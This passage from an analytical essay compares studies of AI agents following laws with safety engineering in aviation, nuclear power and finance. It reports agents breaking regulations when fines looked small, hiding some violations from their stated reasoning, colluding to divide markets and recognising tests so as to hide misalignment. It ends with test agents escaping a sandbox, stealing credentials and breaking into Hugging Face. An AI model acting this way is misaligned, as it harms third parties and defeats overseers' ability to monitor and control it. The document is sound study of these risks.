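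Antisocial punishment was also milder in countries with a stronger rule of law and where people disapproved more strongly of tax evasion and fare-dodging. The rule of law had no clear link with how harshly players punished free-riders. Herrmann and colleagues conclude that good courts make informal punishment work better instead of replacing it. This is plausible, but a comparison of so few countries can't establish it. Reliable courts may reduce the desire for revenge, or people who dislike revenge may find it easier to build reliable courts.

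The experiment is a reason not to simply give every member the power to punish in a group whose members have different values. Nobody in the game announced what counted as a wrong, which is what Ann and Bob needed a guild to do. The obvious next experiment would add such an announcement in Athens or Riyadh and test whether punishment shifted towards free-riders. AI agents from different developers might also disagree about who deserves punishment, and they could retaliate far faster than students can.

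### Pointless rules and learning agents

The earliest experiments with artificial agents tested how a group could learn to enforce rules. In *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (2020; journal version 2022), Köster, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield had agents gather berries in a simulated world. The agents started out knowing nothing and learned by reinforcement, repeating whatever had brought them reward. Some berries were poisonous, but the harm came later, so an agent had trouble working out which berry had caused it.

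A taboo on the poisonous berry made it easier for agents to learn to avoid it, because other agents punished anyone who ate it right away. Surprisingly, when the researchers added a taboo on a harmless berry, agents learned to enforce and obey both taboos faster and more reliably, and the group did better in the middle stages of learning.

*Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* (2018) had already given a mathematical argument that groups with more "silly rules", meaning pointless ones, do better if following those rules has no downside. Suppose a newcomer wants to know whether a group enforces its rules. The group has one important rule, and each day she has a 5% chance of seeing somebody break it. Over ten days, she has a 40% chance of seeing a violation and so learning how the group reacts. If the group also has four pointless rules that people break equally often, her chance rises to 92%.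 Pointless rules also give everyone more practice at punishing violations.

The result is early and narrow. The benefit appeared partway through learning, and the agents were simple programs that had never encountered a rule. Language models are trained on millions of pages about rules, so they have little need for a berry taboo to learn what punishment is. Researchers have since begun studying whether these models follow rules they already understand.

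### Whether AI agents obey the law during a task

In the best study of this question, *Copyright-Bench*, Hui, Bloomfield and Kolt (2026) asked 176 people and AI agents built on 11 models to choose a picture for a website, a T-shirt or a pitch to investors. Half of the 200 pictures were free to use, because the US National Park Service had taken them. The others belonged to a commercial photo library. The researchers matched the two sets for subject and quality, so the only reliable way to tell them apart was to open a file's description and read the copyright notice.

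They tried four versions of the request. One didn't mention copyright, one asked the agent to respect it, one asked it to hurry, and one added that it needn't worry about licences. This table gives the share of attempts that ended with a copyrighted picture, averaged over the three tasks:

| | Neutral | Respect copyright | Hurry | Don't worry about licences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 36% | 2% | 36% | 48% |
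| Claude 4.5 Opus | 38% | 11% | 40% | 21% |
| Llama-4-Scout | 50% | 25% | 54% | 66% |

Of the 11 models, Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Opus had the best overall record and Meta's Llama-4-Scout had the worst. Picking pictures at random would yield a copyrighted one half the time, so Llama's neutral score is consistent with complete indifference to copyright. Its 66% in the last column is harder to explain, because indifference would have produced 50% there too.

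All seven proprietary models chose fewer copyrighted pictures when the user told them to ignore licences, while the four open-weights models, which anyone can download, chose more. Hui and colleagues suggest that any mention of licences may remind the proprietary models to check. Most failures looked like carelessness. In about 45 of the 100 violations the researchers examined, the agent never opened the file description. In about 25 others, it read the description and used the picture anyway, sometimes because it assumed, as a junior designer might, that the client had already paid for everything in the folder.

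The human figures are less precise than they look. If each participant did one task, each combination of task and request had only about 15 people. The study also covers a single area of US law and leaves out cases where copying might count as fair use. Still, the difference after a reminder is fairly convincing. People almost stopped breaking the rule, while the best models still broke it about one time in ten.

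*EU-Agent-Bench* (Lichkovski, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) covers more law but is less realistic. The researchers wrote 60 ordinary requests that an agent could carry out either legally or illegally under European Union law, in areas such as data protection and consumer rights, and used a model to expand these to 600. They tested seven models, looking only at the agent's first response. The best, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, acted legally in 55% of the trials, and the worst, Alibaba's Qwen3 14B, in 38%. Larger models did no better than smaller ones from the same family.

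These percentages are rough because the researchers had to discard trials in which the agent never used the necessary tool, leaving only about 30% of trials in the worst category. The study had no human participants, so we can't know how office workers would have handled the same requests.

Giving Gemini the text of the relevant laws and telling it to comply made almost no difference, but in the copyright test, a one-line reminder prevented most violations. The most likely explanation is that the reminder led agents to check a notice that settled the matter, whereas agents still have to interpret an article of a data protection law. If so, developers who want an AI to follow the law will get better results from turning laws into specific checks than from pasting statutes into its instructions.

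### What a stated fine does

In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) tested whether penalties change an agent's choices. They set up 12 models as a company's purchasing assistant and asked for toner cartridges. For purchases above $1,000, a state regulation called for suppliers with an environmental certificate. The cheapest supplier had no certificate and charged $2,800, while the cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200, so obeying the rule cost the company an extra $2,400.

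The researchers varied how they worded the rule and what they told the agent about enforcement. In some trials they mentioned no fine. In others they told the agent that an audit was unlikely and the fine was $2,400, that an audit was possible and the fine $4,800, or that an audit was likely and the fine $7,200. For a company that cares only about money, a $2,400 fine makes obedience worthwhile only if an audit is certain. The chance of an audit has to exceed 50% for a $4,800 fine and 33% for a $7,200 fine.

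When the instructions used the word "requires" and mentioned no fine, ten of the 12 models chose a certified supplier every time. Adding the small fine reduced compliance in some of them, including Gemini 3 Flash (from 100% to 34%) and Gemma 4 (from 100% to 48%), both from Google. Five models stayed at 100%, so the paper's claim that penalty information substantially reduced compliance in every model doesn't hold for this wording. With a more neutral wording, half the models complied less when the instructions mentioned the small fine. Compliance by xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast fell from 60% to 8%.

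Okamoto and colleagues compare this with a well-known study of daycare centres, where parents began collecting their children later after the centres introduced a late fine. The parents seemed to treat the fine as a price. The agents may have done so too, but a simpler explanation also fits. A regulation with no stated penalty could carry a heavy one, so an agent trying to cut costs has more reason to break the rule once it learns that the fine is small and an audit unlikely. The researchers changed the fine and the odds of an audit together, so their results can't separate the two effects. The largest fine brought Gemini back to 100%.

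News that a similar company had been fined had a much stronger effect than the small fine alone. It raised Grok's compliance from 8% to 92% and Gemini's from 12% to 80%. News that another company had escaped an audit lowered compliance, but the drop was clear in only two models. If these results carry over to real purchasing agents, a regulator could raise compliance considerably by publishing its fines where agents will read them.

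Under the neutral wording with a small fine, adding a deadline to the request cut compliance to 9% or less in all 12 models. Telling the agents to obey every law regardless of what the user asked brought Qwen 3.5 Flash back to 100%, but DeepSeek V3.2 and Gemma stayed at zero. In the copyright test, time pressure had hardly any effect, probably because a free picture is as quick to use as a copyrighted one, whereas the certified suppliers took at least seven days to deliver and the others two or three. Time pressure seems to reduce compliance only when obeying the law would mean missing the deadline.

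In 96% of about 6,700 violations, the agent mentioned the regulation in its stated reasoning before recommending the illegal purchase, so a supervisor who read the reasoning could have caught it. In the other 4%, the agent didn't mention the regulation, and the purchase would have looked like an ordinary bargain. Qwen 3.5 Flash and Mistral Small, which had two of the best compliance records, also had the highest shares of these silent violations.

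The study used one imaginary purchase, and 25 trials per combination leave a margin of error of roughly ten percentage points. More importantly, the fine fell on the agent's employer, so the results show how an agent weighs its employer's money against the law, which is what a regulator of purchasing agents needs to know. There appears to be no good study of whether an AI would avoid a penalty that took away something it wanted for itself, and the arguments for controlling AIs through fines on their own property depend on that.

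### Institutions for groups of AI agents

*Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) gave seven AI agents the same choice between sanctioning and sanction-free groups that people had faced. The agents played for 15 rounds and couldn't talk to one another. The researchers compared ordinary language models, such as GPT-4o, with reasoning models, such as o1 and o3-mini, which work through a problem at length before answering. They reported that the reasoning models became free-riders.

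This is a bad sign for schemes that rely on AI agents to punish one another. In both the human and AI versions, the experimenters shuffled the players' labels each round, so nobody could build a reputation as a reliable enforcer. Bob joined the boycott because staying out would have lost him Ann's support, but these players had no such reason to punish. Many of the human players punished free-riders anyway, probably because free-riders made them angry. A model that carefully works through its options will calculate that punishing costs it a token and earns it nothing. The study's reasoning models are now old, and later ones may behave differently, but careful reasoning alone doesn't give an agent a motive to enforce the rules.

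An outside enforcer avoids this problem. Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) tested one in *Institutional AI* on AI agents running competing firms. In each round, two firms each chose how much of two products to make, and prices fell as total output rose. Suppose the price of each product is $100 minus 50 cents for every unit on sale, and each unit costs $40 to make. Competing firms would each make 40 units of each product. The price would be $60 and each firm would earn $1,600. If each firm instead left one product to the other and made 60 units of its own, the price would be $70 and each would earn $1,800. Customers would pay more for fewer units, even if the firms had never communicated.

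The researchers compared three conditions, with 90 runs of each. The agents came from OpenAI, Google and xAI, and some runs matched two different models against each other. In the first condition, the firms faced no restraints. In the second, written instructions forbade collusion. In the third, a program monitored the published quantities and prices, warned firms that seemed to be dividing the market, and fined or suspended them if they continued. It also sent every firm its current standing in each round and provided a way to have penalties lifted.

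Severe collusion occurred in 50% of the unrestrained runs and 5.6% of the runs with the enforcement program. The average collusion score fell from 3.1 to 1.8 on the researchers' scale from 0 (no evidence) to 4 (severe). The written ban produced no reliable improvement.

A penalty deters a firm that cares only about profit from colluding if pS ≥ Δπ, where p is the chance of punishment, S is the loss from punishment and Δπ is the extra profit from colluding. In the example, colluding earns each firm an extra $200 a round. If the program catches collusion a quarter of the time, the penalty must be at least $800.

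The experiment may overstate the effect of enforcement. The program looked for signs that the firms had divided the market, and the researchers used the same division to measure success, so a firm could learn to make a little of both products and still keep prices high. Only the firms under enforcement received a notice about their conduct every round, so the reminders may explain part of the improvement. The researchers were testing their own proposal, and an independent team should repeat the experiment with price as the main outcome.

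Even so, it's the best evidence so far that enforcement can restrain AI agents when a written prohibition doesn't. It doesn't test whether law works among agents with different values, because every firm wanted profit. Researchers could test that by giving one agent a goal that money doesn't help it reach and seeing whether fines still restrained it, but none of these studies did.

### Why good conduct in a test may not last

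A model may behave well because it has detected that it is being tested, just as some malware behaves harmlessly when it detects a simulated computer. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* cites several studies in which models recognised safety tests, and others in which they sometimes concealed their misalignment. If models behave better in these experiments because they recognise them as tests, they will break the law more often in real use. Okamoto and colleagues tried to make their test harder to recognise by placing their assistant in an ordinary-looking office chat. But every certified supplier on their list was slower, more expensive and of lower quality than every uncertified one, and an observant model might suspect a test from that pattern.

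The experiments could also overstate how often models break rules. People who rob banks in video games rarely rob real ones, and a model that takes a scenario for fiction may similarly break rules it would otherwise keep. Nobody knows which effect is larger, so there's no simple way to correct the published percentages.

A model also loses nothing real when it is penalized in a simulation. Herrmann's students went home with less money if others punished them, while a fine on an imaginary firm is only text in the agent's instructions. This matters little for a purchasing agent, which will also learn about fines by reading about them in real use, but it matters a great deal for Salib and Goldstein's proposal, in which an AI keeps the peace to protect its own earnings. An AI with real savings might guard them more carefully than any model guards imaginary tokens, or it might not care about them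 at all.

Some researchers use language models as cheap substitutes for human participants, but in the copyright study this would have got the direction of an effect wrong. When the request dismissed licences, people chose more copyrighted pictures and Claude chose fewer. The human experiments may likewise be a poor guide to AI behaviour, since students cooperated partly because of anger and a sense of fairness, which an AI may not have.

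Running many trials can also give false confidence. Running one model 240 times is more like asking one person the same question 240 times than like asking 240 people. The results give precise evidence about that model and that wording, but much weaker evidence about next year's model. Economists made a similar mistake when they treated results from American and Western European students as facts about people in general. A published test may also end up in a later model's training data, so that the model learns the answers. Partly for this reason, MAC-Bench is dynamic instead of fixed. *Beyond Goodhart's Law* (2026) introduced it to test groups of agents on tasks that conflict with regulations.

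Companies could check some of this by auditing a random sample of their agents' actions. A firm whose purchasing agent placed 10,000 orders last year could have a lawyer review 300 of them. If she found no violations, the firm could be about 95% confident that the true rate was below 1%. That would be better evidence about routine purchases than any simulation. An audit wouldn't help with an agent that breaks the law only once, when it can gain so much that no later penalty matters. None of the experiments gave a player that chance either.

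## Safety engineering and regulation in other hazardous industries

A lawyer who checks 300 of an AI agent's orders can estimate how often it makes routine mistakes but learns almost nothing about the chance of a disaster. Managers of chemical plants and nuclear reactors have the same problem, because the accidents they fear most are too rare for them to estimate the risk by counting past cases. Safety engineers therefore break a rare accident into smaller failures that happen often enough to measure.

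### From hazards to probabilities

Suppose a depot fills a large petrol tank from a pipeline. A team of engineers first reviews the design one part at a time, asking what would happen if the flow were too high, too low, absent or reversed. Too much flow would make the tank overflow, and the vapour could explode.

The team then works backwards from the overflow in a diagram called a fault tree. The tank overflows only if the operator fails to stop the flow and the automatic cut-off also fails. The operator fails if the gauge sticks or if he misses the alarm. If the gauge sticks in 1% of fillings and he misses the alarm in 2%, he fails in about 3%. If the cut-off fails 1% of the time, the chance of an overflow is 3% × 1%, or 3 in 10,000. At 100 fillings a year, that is about one overflow every 33 years. The tree also shows where to spend money, because an alarm that nobody could miss would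 remove two-thirds of the risk.

This combination of failures occurred at the Buncefield depot north of London in 2005, when a gauge stuck and the cut-off switch did not work. The resulting explosion injured 43 people.

An event tree runs forwards, from an initial fault through each safeguard that might stop it. Nuclear engineers combine event trees with fault trees in probabilistic risk assessment. Siu, Stutzke and colleagues (2016), in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking*, explain that engineers use it to assess what can go wrong, how likely that is and what the consequences would be.

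### Barriers that fail together

Multiplying the probabilities is correct only if the safeguards fail independently. Two independent barriers that each fail 1% of the time will fail together once in 10,000 uses. But suppose a tenth of each barrier's failures have a cause that disables both, such as a flood. The chance that both fail is then:

0.1 × 0.01 + (0.9 × 0.01)² = 0.001 + 0.000081 ≈ 0.0011

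That is about one in 1,000, roughly ten times the first estimate. A third barrier with the same weakness would hardly help, because the flood would disable it too. Moving one barrier to higher ground would help more. If that cut shared failures from a tenth of each barrier's failures to a hundredth, both barriers would fail together about once in 5,000 uses.

The Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan had 13 backup diesel generators, and in 2011 a single tsunami knocked out 12 of them.

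Copies of one AI model have a similar weakness. Suppose one copy writes software, another checks it, and each misses a dangerous flaw 1% of the time. Because they had the same training, they perhaps share 90% of those misses. The chance that a flaw gets past both is then about 0.9%, so the second copy catches only a tenth of what the first missed, and adding a hundred more copies would not help.

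The 90% figure is invented, but developers could measure the real one by planting flaws and counting how often both copies miss the same flaw. This would work for honest mistakes, but not if the model was hiding flaws on purpose.

A single design fault can also affect many copies of a product at once. In 2018 and 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, killing 346 people, after the same flight software on each plane acted on a bad reading from one sensor. Regulators grounded every 737 MAX, and the grounding lasted 20 months in the United States. They would find it harder to shut down an AI model that thousands of hospitals and banks relied on, and they couldn't recall one that anybody could download.

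### Writing down why a system is safe

In 1988, workers on the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea restarted a pump without knowing that the day shift had removed its safety valve. The fire killed 167 people. Afterwards, Britain required offshore operators to write safety cases. In a safety case, the operator makes a claim, such as "a major gas leak will happen less than once in 10,000 years", divides it into smaller claims and gives evidence for each. This puts the burden of proof on the operator rather than the inspector.

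*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) adapted the idea to advanced AI. A developer might argue that its model lacks the ability to cause a catastrophe, that outside controls would prevent one, or that the model would behave well even if it had the chance to cause one. The first argument is the easiest to support with tests, but it stops holding as models become more capable. The third needs evidence about a model's motives, which nobody yet knows how to collect reliably.

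An organization can write a safety case without thinking hard about safety. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the people who wrote it had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for 30 years, and had treated the work as paperwork. A company eager to release an AI model could easily do the same, so somebody with no stake in the release should try to refute its safety case.

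### How flying became safer

Commercial aviation has improved steadily for half a century. MIT News reported calculations by Arnold Barnett, an MIT professor, of how many passengers boarded a flight worldwide for each one who died, and MIT News later extended the series to 2022:

| Period | Boardings per passenger death |
|---|---|
| 1968–1977 | 350,000 |
| 1978–1987 | 750,000 |
| 1988–1997 | 1.3 million |
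| 1998–2007 | 2.7 million |
| 2008–2017 | 7.9 million |
| 2018–2022 | 13.7 million |

The rate of fatal airline accidents fell from one per 3.5 million flights in 2012–2016 to one per 5.6 million in 2021–2025, according to the airlines' trade association, IATA (2026).

Figures for a single year are much less informative. IATA counted eight fatal accidents in 2025, up from seven. ICAO, the United Nations aviation agency, counted four, or 0.11 per million departures, down from ten. They use different definitions, so they disagree even about whether the number rose. Both found that deaths increased, largely because of the crash of Air India flight 171. Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026) leaves out that crash, which involved a Boeing aircraft, because an international group had classed its cause as unknown or undetermined. An AI company that kept its own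 accident statistics would face similar choices about what to count.

Aviation had good conditions for learning. Airlines made 38.7 million flights in 2025, many in the same few types of aircraft, so a weakness in one aircraft was likely to show up in others. Most accidents were also survivable, and 1,574 of the 2,219 jet accidents Boeing counts since 1959 killed nobody. The crews could usually explain what had happened, and investigators could examine the aircraft.

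Near-miss reporting took longer to get right. In 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United crew had narrowly missed the same mountain after misunderstanding the same kind of instruction, but the warning hadn't reached other airlines. The US government then set up a confidential system for reporting near misses. NASA runs it, so pilots don't have to report their mistakes to the agency that can suspend their licences. They also usually avoid a penalty for an honest mistake they report.

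The Chicago Convention, an international treaty, requires governments to investigate aviation accidents, but IATA found that they completed only 63% of the required reports for accidents between 2019 and 2023, and 19% in Africa. If governments neglect this duty after a plane crash, they will probably also neglect to investigate when an AI agent nearly causes an accident and no outsider notices.

Better equipment explains some of the improvement too. Airbus's *Fatal Accidents* puts the 2025 rate for the newest generation of jets at 0.04 fatal accidents per million flights, about a third of the previous generation's rate. Airbus sells the newer jets, and airlines that can afford them may also train their pilots better, so the comparison probably overstates the effect of the technology.

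### How often reactors melt down

Nuclear engineers have far less experience to learn from. IAEA (2026) figures show 417 reactors in operation, and their designs and sites vary widely.

In 1975 a study for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) estimated that a reactor's core would melt once in 20,000 reactor-years (one reactor-year is one reactor running for a year). Rose and Sweeting (2018) compared this estimate with the actual record in *Severe Nuclear Accidents and Learning Effects*. By the end of 2011 the world's power reactors had run for 14,766 reactor-years and had four core-melt accidents, or one per 3,700 reactor-years. With so few accidents, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from one in 1,442 to one in 13,548 reactor-years.

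If the 1975 estimate had applied to reactors worldwide, the chance of four or more accidents by then would have been below 1%. But the study was about American reactors, which had run for about 3,700 reactor-years with one core melt, at Three Mile Island in 1979. If the estimate was right, the chance of at least one core melt in that time was about 17%, so the American record alone doesn't refute the estimate.

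The world figure also depends on how people count accidents. Three reactors melted down at Fukushima, and Rose and Sweeting treat them as one accident because they had the same cause. Siu and colleagues describe published estimates of core damage, a somewhat broader category, that range from one in 10,000 to one in 500 reactor-years. The highest estimate covers only reactors with containment similar to Fukushima's, which had run for 1,900 reactor-years, and counts the three meltdowns separately. That gives about one in 600, which was rounded up to the published one in 500. Counting the meltdowns as one accident would give one in 1,900.

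Siu and colleagues, in a report for the NRC, think such averages are too crude for regulating any particular plant. This is a reasonable objection, since a reactor on a river in Illinois doesn't face a tsunami. Studies of individual American boiling-water reactors give figures from about one in 12,500 to one in 250,000, but these studies leave out whatever the analysts didn't think of. In 1975 a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama damaged the cables for many safety systems. The major study finished that year had treated fire only briefly, and analysts built detailed fire models afterwards.

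No one can check the newest estimates against operating experience. NRC's *Core Damage Frequency (CDF)* (2011), an exhibit in a licensing case, gives the AP1000 reactor a core damage rate of about one per 2 million reactor-years. If all 417 of today's reactors were AP1000s, the average wait for one such accident would be about 4,700 years.

Plant studies are still useful because engineers can estimate how often individual parts fail from records of thousands of similar pumps and valves, even when the failure rate for the whole plant doesn't come from experience. AI developers have no records like these, and it isn't clear what the parts of a neural network would be.

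Evidence that nuclear operators learn from smaller accidents is mixed. In a list of 99 events, Rose and Sweeting found that the rate of events fell from 0.010 per reactor-year in 1963 to 0.004 in 2010. A shorter list of 16 events showed no obvious trend after the early years. Governments must report serious events to the IAEA, but the public can see those reports for only 12 months, so the researchers relied on lists compiled by a newspaper and an academic.

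### Whether good organisations can prevent accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow doubted that more barriers would solve the problem. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), he argued that serious accidents are inevitable in systems whose parts interact in ways operators can't foresee and where one failure leads to the next before anyone can step in. A university is complicated too, but its staff usually have days to correct a mistake, while a reactor's operators have minutes.

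At Three Mile Island, a valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light in the control room showed that the valve had received the signal to close, and the operators assumed it had closed. Other instruments suggested that the reactor had too much water, so they cut back the emergency supply. Each step made sense to them, but about half the core melted. The containment building kept most of the radioactive material inside, so the accident is also an argument for having another barrier.

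Perrow thought that better management couldn't fix such systems. People on the spot need the freedom to improvise when parts of the system interact unexpectedly, but they also need to follow strict central procedures because failures move fast. He did not see how an organisation could have both, and he wanted to abandon nuclear power and nuclear weapons.

A group at Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, studied organisations that seemed to manage it anyway. On US aircraft carriers, crews launched and landed jets within seconds of one another on a crowded deck, with few serious accidents. They followed a strict hierarchy in quiet periods, but during busy flying periods even a junior sailor could stop a landing. In one well-known case, a sailor reported that he had lost a tool on deck. His commanders diverted airborne aircraft to bases on land until somebody found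 the tool, and the next day they honoured him at a ceremony.

These researchers chose organisations with good records, so they couldn't show that the same habits had been missing where accidents happened. Carrier crews also practise the dangerous task every day and see immediately when it goes wrong, but a company trying to prevent an AI takeover would get no such practice.

The political scientist Scott Sagan tested the two theories on American nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He thought this would be a hard case for Perrow, because no weapon had gone off by accident and no false alarm had started a war. But the archives contained many close calls. During the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, a guard at an air base in Duluth, Minnesota, mistook a bear climbing the fence for an intruder, shot at it and set off an alarm. At a base in Wisconsin, faulty wiring turned the alarm into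 an order for nuclear-armed fighters to take off. An officer drove onto the runway to stop them.

Some of the danger came from the safeguards. In 1968 a B-52 carrying four hydrogen bombs crashed near an early-warning radar at Thule in Greenland. The Air Force kept a bomber there to watch the radar, so that the crew could confirm whether a lost signal meant an attack. If one of the bombs had exploded, it could have destroyed both the radar and the bomber, which would have looked very much like a Soviet strike.

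Sagan concluded that the evidence fitted Perrow's theory better. He also found that officers had reasons to hide mistakes or blame individuals, so the organisation learned less than it should have. Something prevented an accident in each near miss he studied, and defenders of the Berkeley research can fairly count the officer on the runway as a success. But he was a lucky last resort, because the fighters might have taken off if he had arrived a little later.

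AI agents have both of Perrow's features, since they can act within seconds and affect one another in ways nobody planned. An AI monitor that can shut down other agents is a useful barrier, but a false alarm could make it shut down a hospital's systems. The easiest remedy may be to add delays. A bank could let an agent prepare a large transfer at once but hold the money for a day so that people have time to notice a mistake.

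### What other regulators could contribute

Financial regulators test whether firms could survive a hypothetical crisis. In 2009 the US Federal Reserve applied the same recession scenario to 19 large banks and estimated how much each would lose. Ten had to raise a total of about $75 billion. An AI regulator could set a similar stress test, in which every developer had to show how it would respond if thieves stole its best model or an agent disabled its own monitoring. The test's value would depend heavily on the scenario. The Federal Reserve's main scenario for 2022 assumed that interest rates would stay low. Silicon Valley Bank, which failed in 2023 after rates rose, wasn't yet subject to the test but might well have passed it.

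AI Frontiers' *AI Risk Management Can Learn a Lot From Other Industries* (2025) recommends following finance in making one named person responsible for each kind of risk and having those people meet regularly. It also recommends using both internal and external auditors. Airlines on IATA's audit register had 0.98 accidents per million flights in 2025, compared with 2.55 for other airlines. Careful airlines may be more likely to join the register, so the audits may not explain the whole difference.

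Drug regulators require proof before a product goes on sale. A company tests a new drug on a few dozen people, then hundreds, then usually thousands, and the regulator can refuse to approve it. In 1960 Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the US Food and Drug Administration, delayed approval of thalidomide because she wanted more evidence of its safety. The drug caused severe birth defects in thousands of children elsewhere but few in the United States.

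AI developers could likewise release a model to a few users first and expand only if nothing went wrong. But an early trial predicts less about an AI model than about a drug. A drug stays the same after approval, and human bodies are similar enough that later patients will probably respond as trial patients did, whereas developers update their models and users connect them to new tools. A standard drug review also takes about ten months, and an AI developer may have a newer model by then. Approval before sale would also come too late if a dangerous model escaped during training or while the developer was using it internally.

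Environmental regulators protect people who never agreed to a risk. A factory's customers may benefit from its low prices while its neighbours breathe the smoke. If a terrorist used an AI model to make a biological weapon, most of the victims would likewise be neither the developer nor its customers. AI Frontiers suggests copying how environmental assessors weigh different kinds of harm, such as damage to health and to the economy, when the quality of the evidence varies.

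Environmental regulators have also dealt with products that behave differently when tested. Volkswagen sold about 11 million diesel cars with software that recognised an emissions test and reduced emissions while it lasted. Researchers helped to expose the fraud by measuring emissions on ordinary roads. AI regulators could likewise check models in normal use, though a capable model might have more ways to evade detection than the cars' software did.

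Liability law lets victims sue after they have been harmed. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) points out that American developers already have a duty to take reasonable care. Courts often judge care by what the rest of an industry does, so if most developers wrote safety cases, a developer that didn't would look negligent. Judges can also respond to a new kind of harm without waiting for a regulator to write a rule, and a company may find it harder to lobby many courts than one agency.

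But the threat of a lawsuit is weakest for the largest disasters. Suppose a company worth $10 billion has a model with a 1% chance of causing $100 billion of harm, and a $300 million safeguard would remove the risk. The safeguard is worth buying because it prevents an expected $1 billion of harm. But the victims could collect at most $10 billion, so the company's own expected loss is only $100 million, and leaving the safeguard out would save it an expected $200 million.

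US law partly solves this for nuclear plants by requiring operators to buy insurance and to pay into a shared fund after a serious accident at any plant, although it also caps their liability. Van der Merwe and colleagues add that victims may be unable to prove which model harmed them, and that cases can take years. They would choose regulation over lawsuits if they could have only one.

### What AI developers and regulators had adopted by 2026

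By early 2025, several leading developers, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, had published safety frameworks. These set out which dangerous abilities the company will test for and what safeguards it will add if it finds them. They resemble an airline's internal safety rules, except that the developer is free to change them. In February 2026, according to Semafor, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards.

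The European Union has gone further with a code of practice under its AI Act, which asks developers of the most capable models to explain in writing why the risks are acceptable, bring in outside evaluators and report serious incidents within days. This comes close to combining a safety case with aviation's reporting rules. Most large Western developers signed the code in 2025, but Meta refused. The EU has postponed the Act's separate duties for high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, until December 2027 at the earliest. A California law that took effect in January 2026 requires large developers to publish their frameworks and report critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days.

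Neither Europe nor the United States requires a new general-purpose AI model to be approved before release, as a new drug must be. China comes closer, because companies there have to pass a security assessment and register many public chatbots before launch, although the assessment mostly covers the content of the chatbot's answers. European liability rules that apply from December 2026 treat software as a product, while American courts have mostly declined to do so.

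### Whether AI needs its own methods

Grotto and his colleagues' proposal to treat AI risks as extensions of older ones is practical in part because AI systems will run inside power plants and banks that already have risk managers. Separate AI rules could leave risks that neither they nor existing risk management covers. Grotto told Stanford HAI that regulators should first find out where their existing frameworks fall short. AI Frontiers similarly criticizes AI companies for repeatedly reinventing standard practice under new names. It acknowledges that AI risk changes quickly, involves adversaries, covers many kinds of harm and threatens society as a whole, and that no other field deals with all four. It therefore recommends borrowing from a different field for each.

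Borrowing methods from other industries works well for everyday harms, but the methods can conflict. Drug-style approval protects the public by being slow, while a financial trading desk stays safe by reacting quickly. A regulator who wanted both would have to decide which changes to a model require a new review.

Standard safety methods also rarely account for adversaries, which is one reason Shlegeris prefers the study of insider threats. A fault tree treats a 1% failure rate as fixed, even if an adversary is looking for that failure to exploit it. Aviation does face some deliberate interference. IATA says reports of false satellite navigation signals rose 193% between 2023 and 2025, and crews have coped by using other instruments.

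Insiders have been harder to stop than outsiders. After the attacks of September 2001, airlines fitted reinforced cockpit doors to keep hijackers out. In 2015 a Germanwings co-pilot locked his captain out behind one of those doors and flew into a mountain, killing all 150 people on board. A misaligned AI could similarly use security measures it controlled to lock out the people trying to stop it.

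Another obstacle is that faults in an AI model can be hard to isolate and repair. Stanford HAI notes that software companies catalogue security holes and patch them one by one, whereas a weakness in an AI model can be part of how it learned its task. Retraining a model to fix one behaviour may alter others, so engineers can be less sure of what they have changed than when they replace a faulty valve.

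AI models change quickly, which makes evidence about them go out of date but also means a developer can correct every copy of a model overnight. An airline may need years to refit its fleet. Redwood Research points out that safety engineers have worked out how to write safety cases that they can revise as a system improves. A developer could do the same for small updates, but a much more capable model might invalidate the argument's basic premises.

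AI developers have neither a long safety record like aviation's nor data on parts like the nuclear industry's to help them estimate the risk of catastrophe. Testing can't easily make up for this. If a developer ran a million realistic tests without a disaster, it could be 95% confident that the disaster rate was below about three per million tasks. A model that handled a billion tasks a year could still cause up to about 3,000 disasters a year. The estimate would also be invalid for a model that behaved well only during tests.

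## Incidents with AI agents as a test of the analogies

Safety tests can cause the kind of harm that testers hope to prevent. In the summer of 2026, two AI developers and a British government institute reported that agents in their cybersecurity tests had broken into outsiders' computers or tried to trick strangers. These cases offer a first chance to compare what the older disciplines would have predicted with what AI agents did.

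In these tests, a tester hides a piece of data, called a flag, on a computer and tells an agent to break in and fetch it. To measure how dangerous a model could be, testers usually switch off the filters that stop it from helping hackers.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on a test called ExploitGym. Each was supposed to work in a sandbox, a computing environment cut off from other agents and the internet. OpenAI (2026) reports that agents began reaching the internet on 8 July and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, between 11 and 13 July. They obtained credentials for its systems and downloaded four private collections of code. They also misused an account and an application belonging to customers of two other companies.

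OpenAI invited two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research to study the agents' behaviour. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model.

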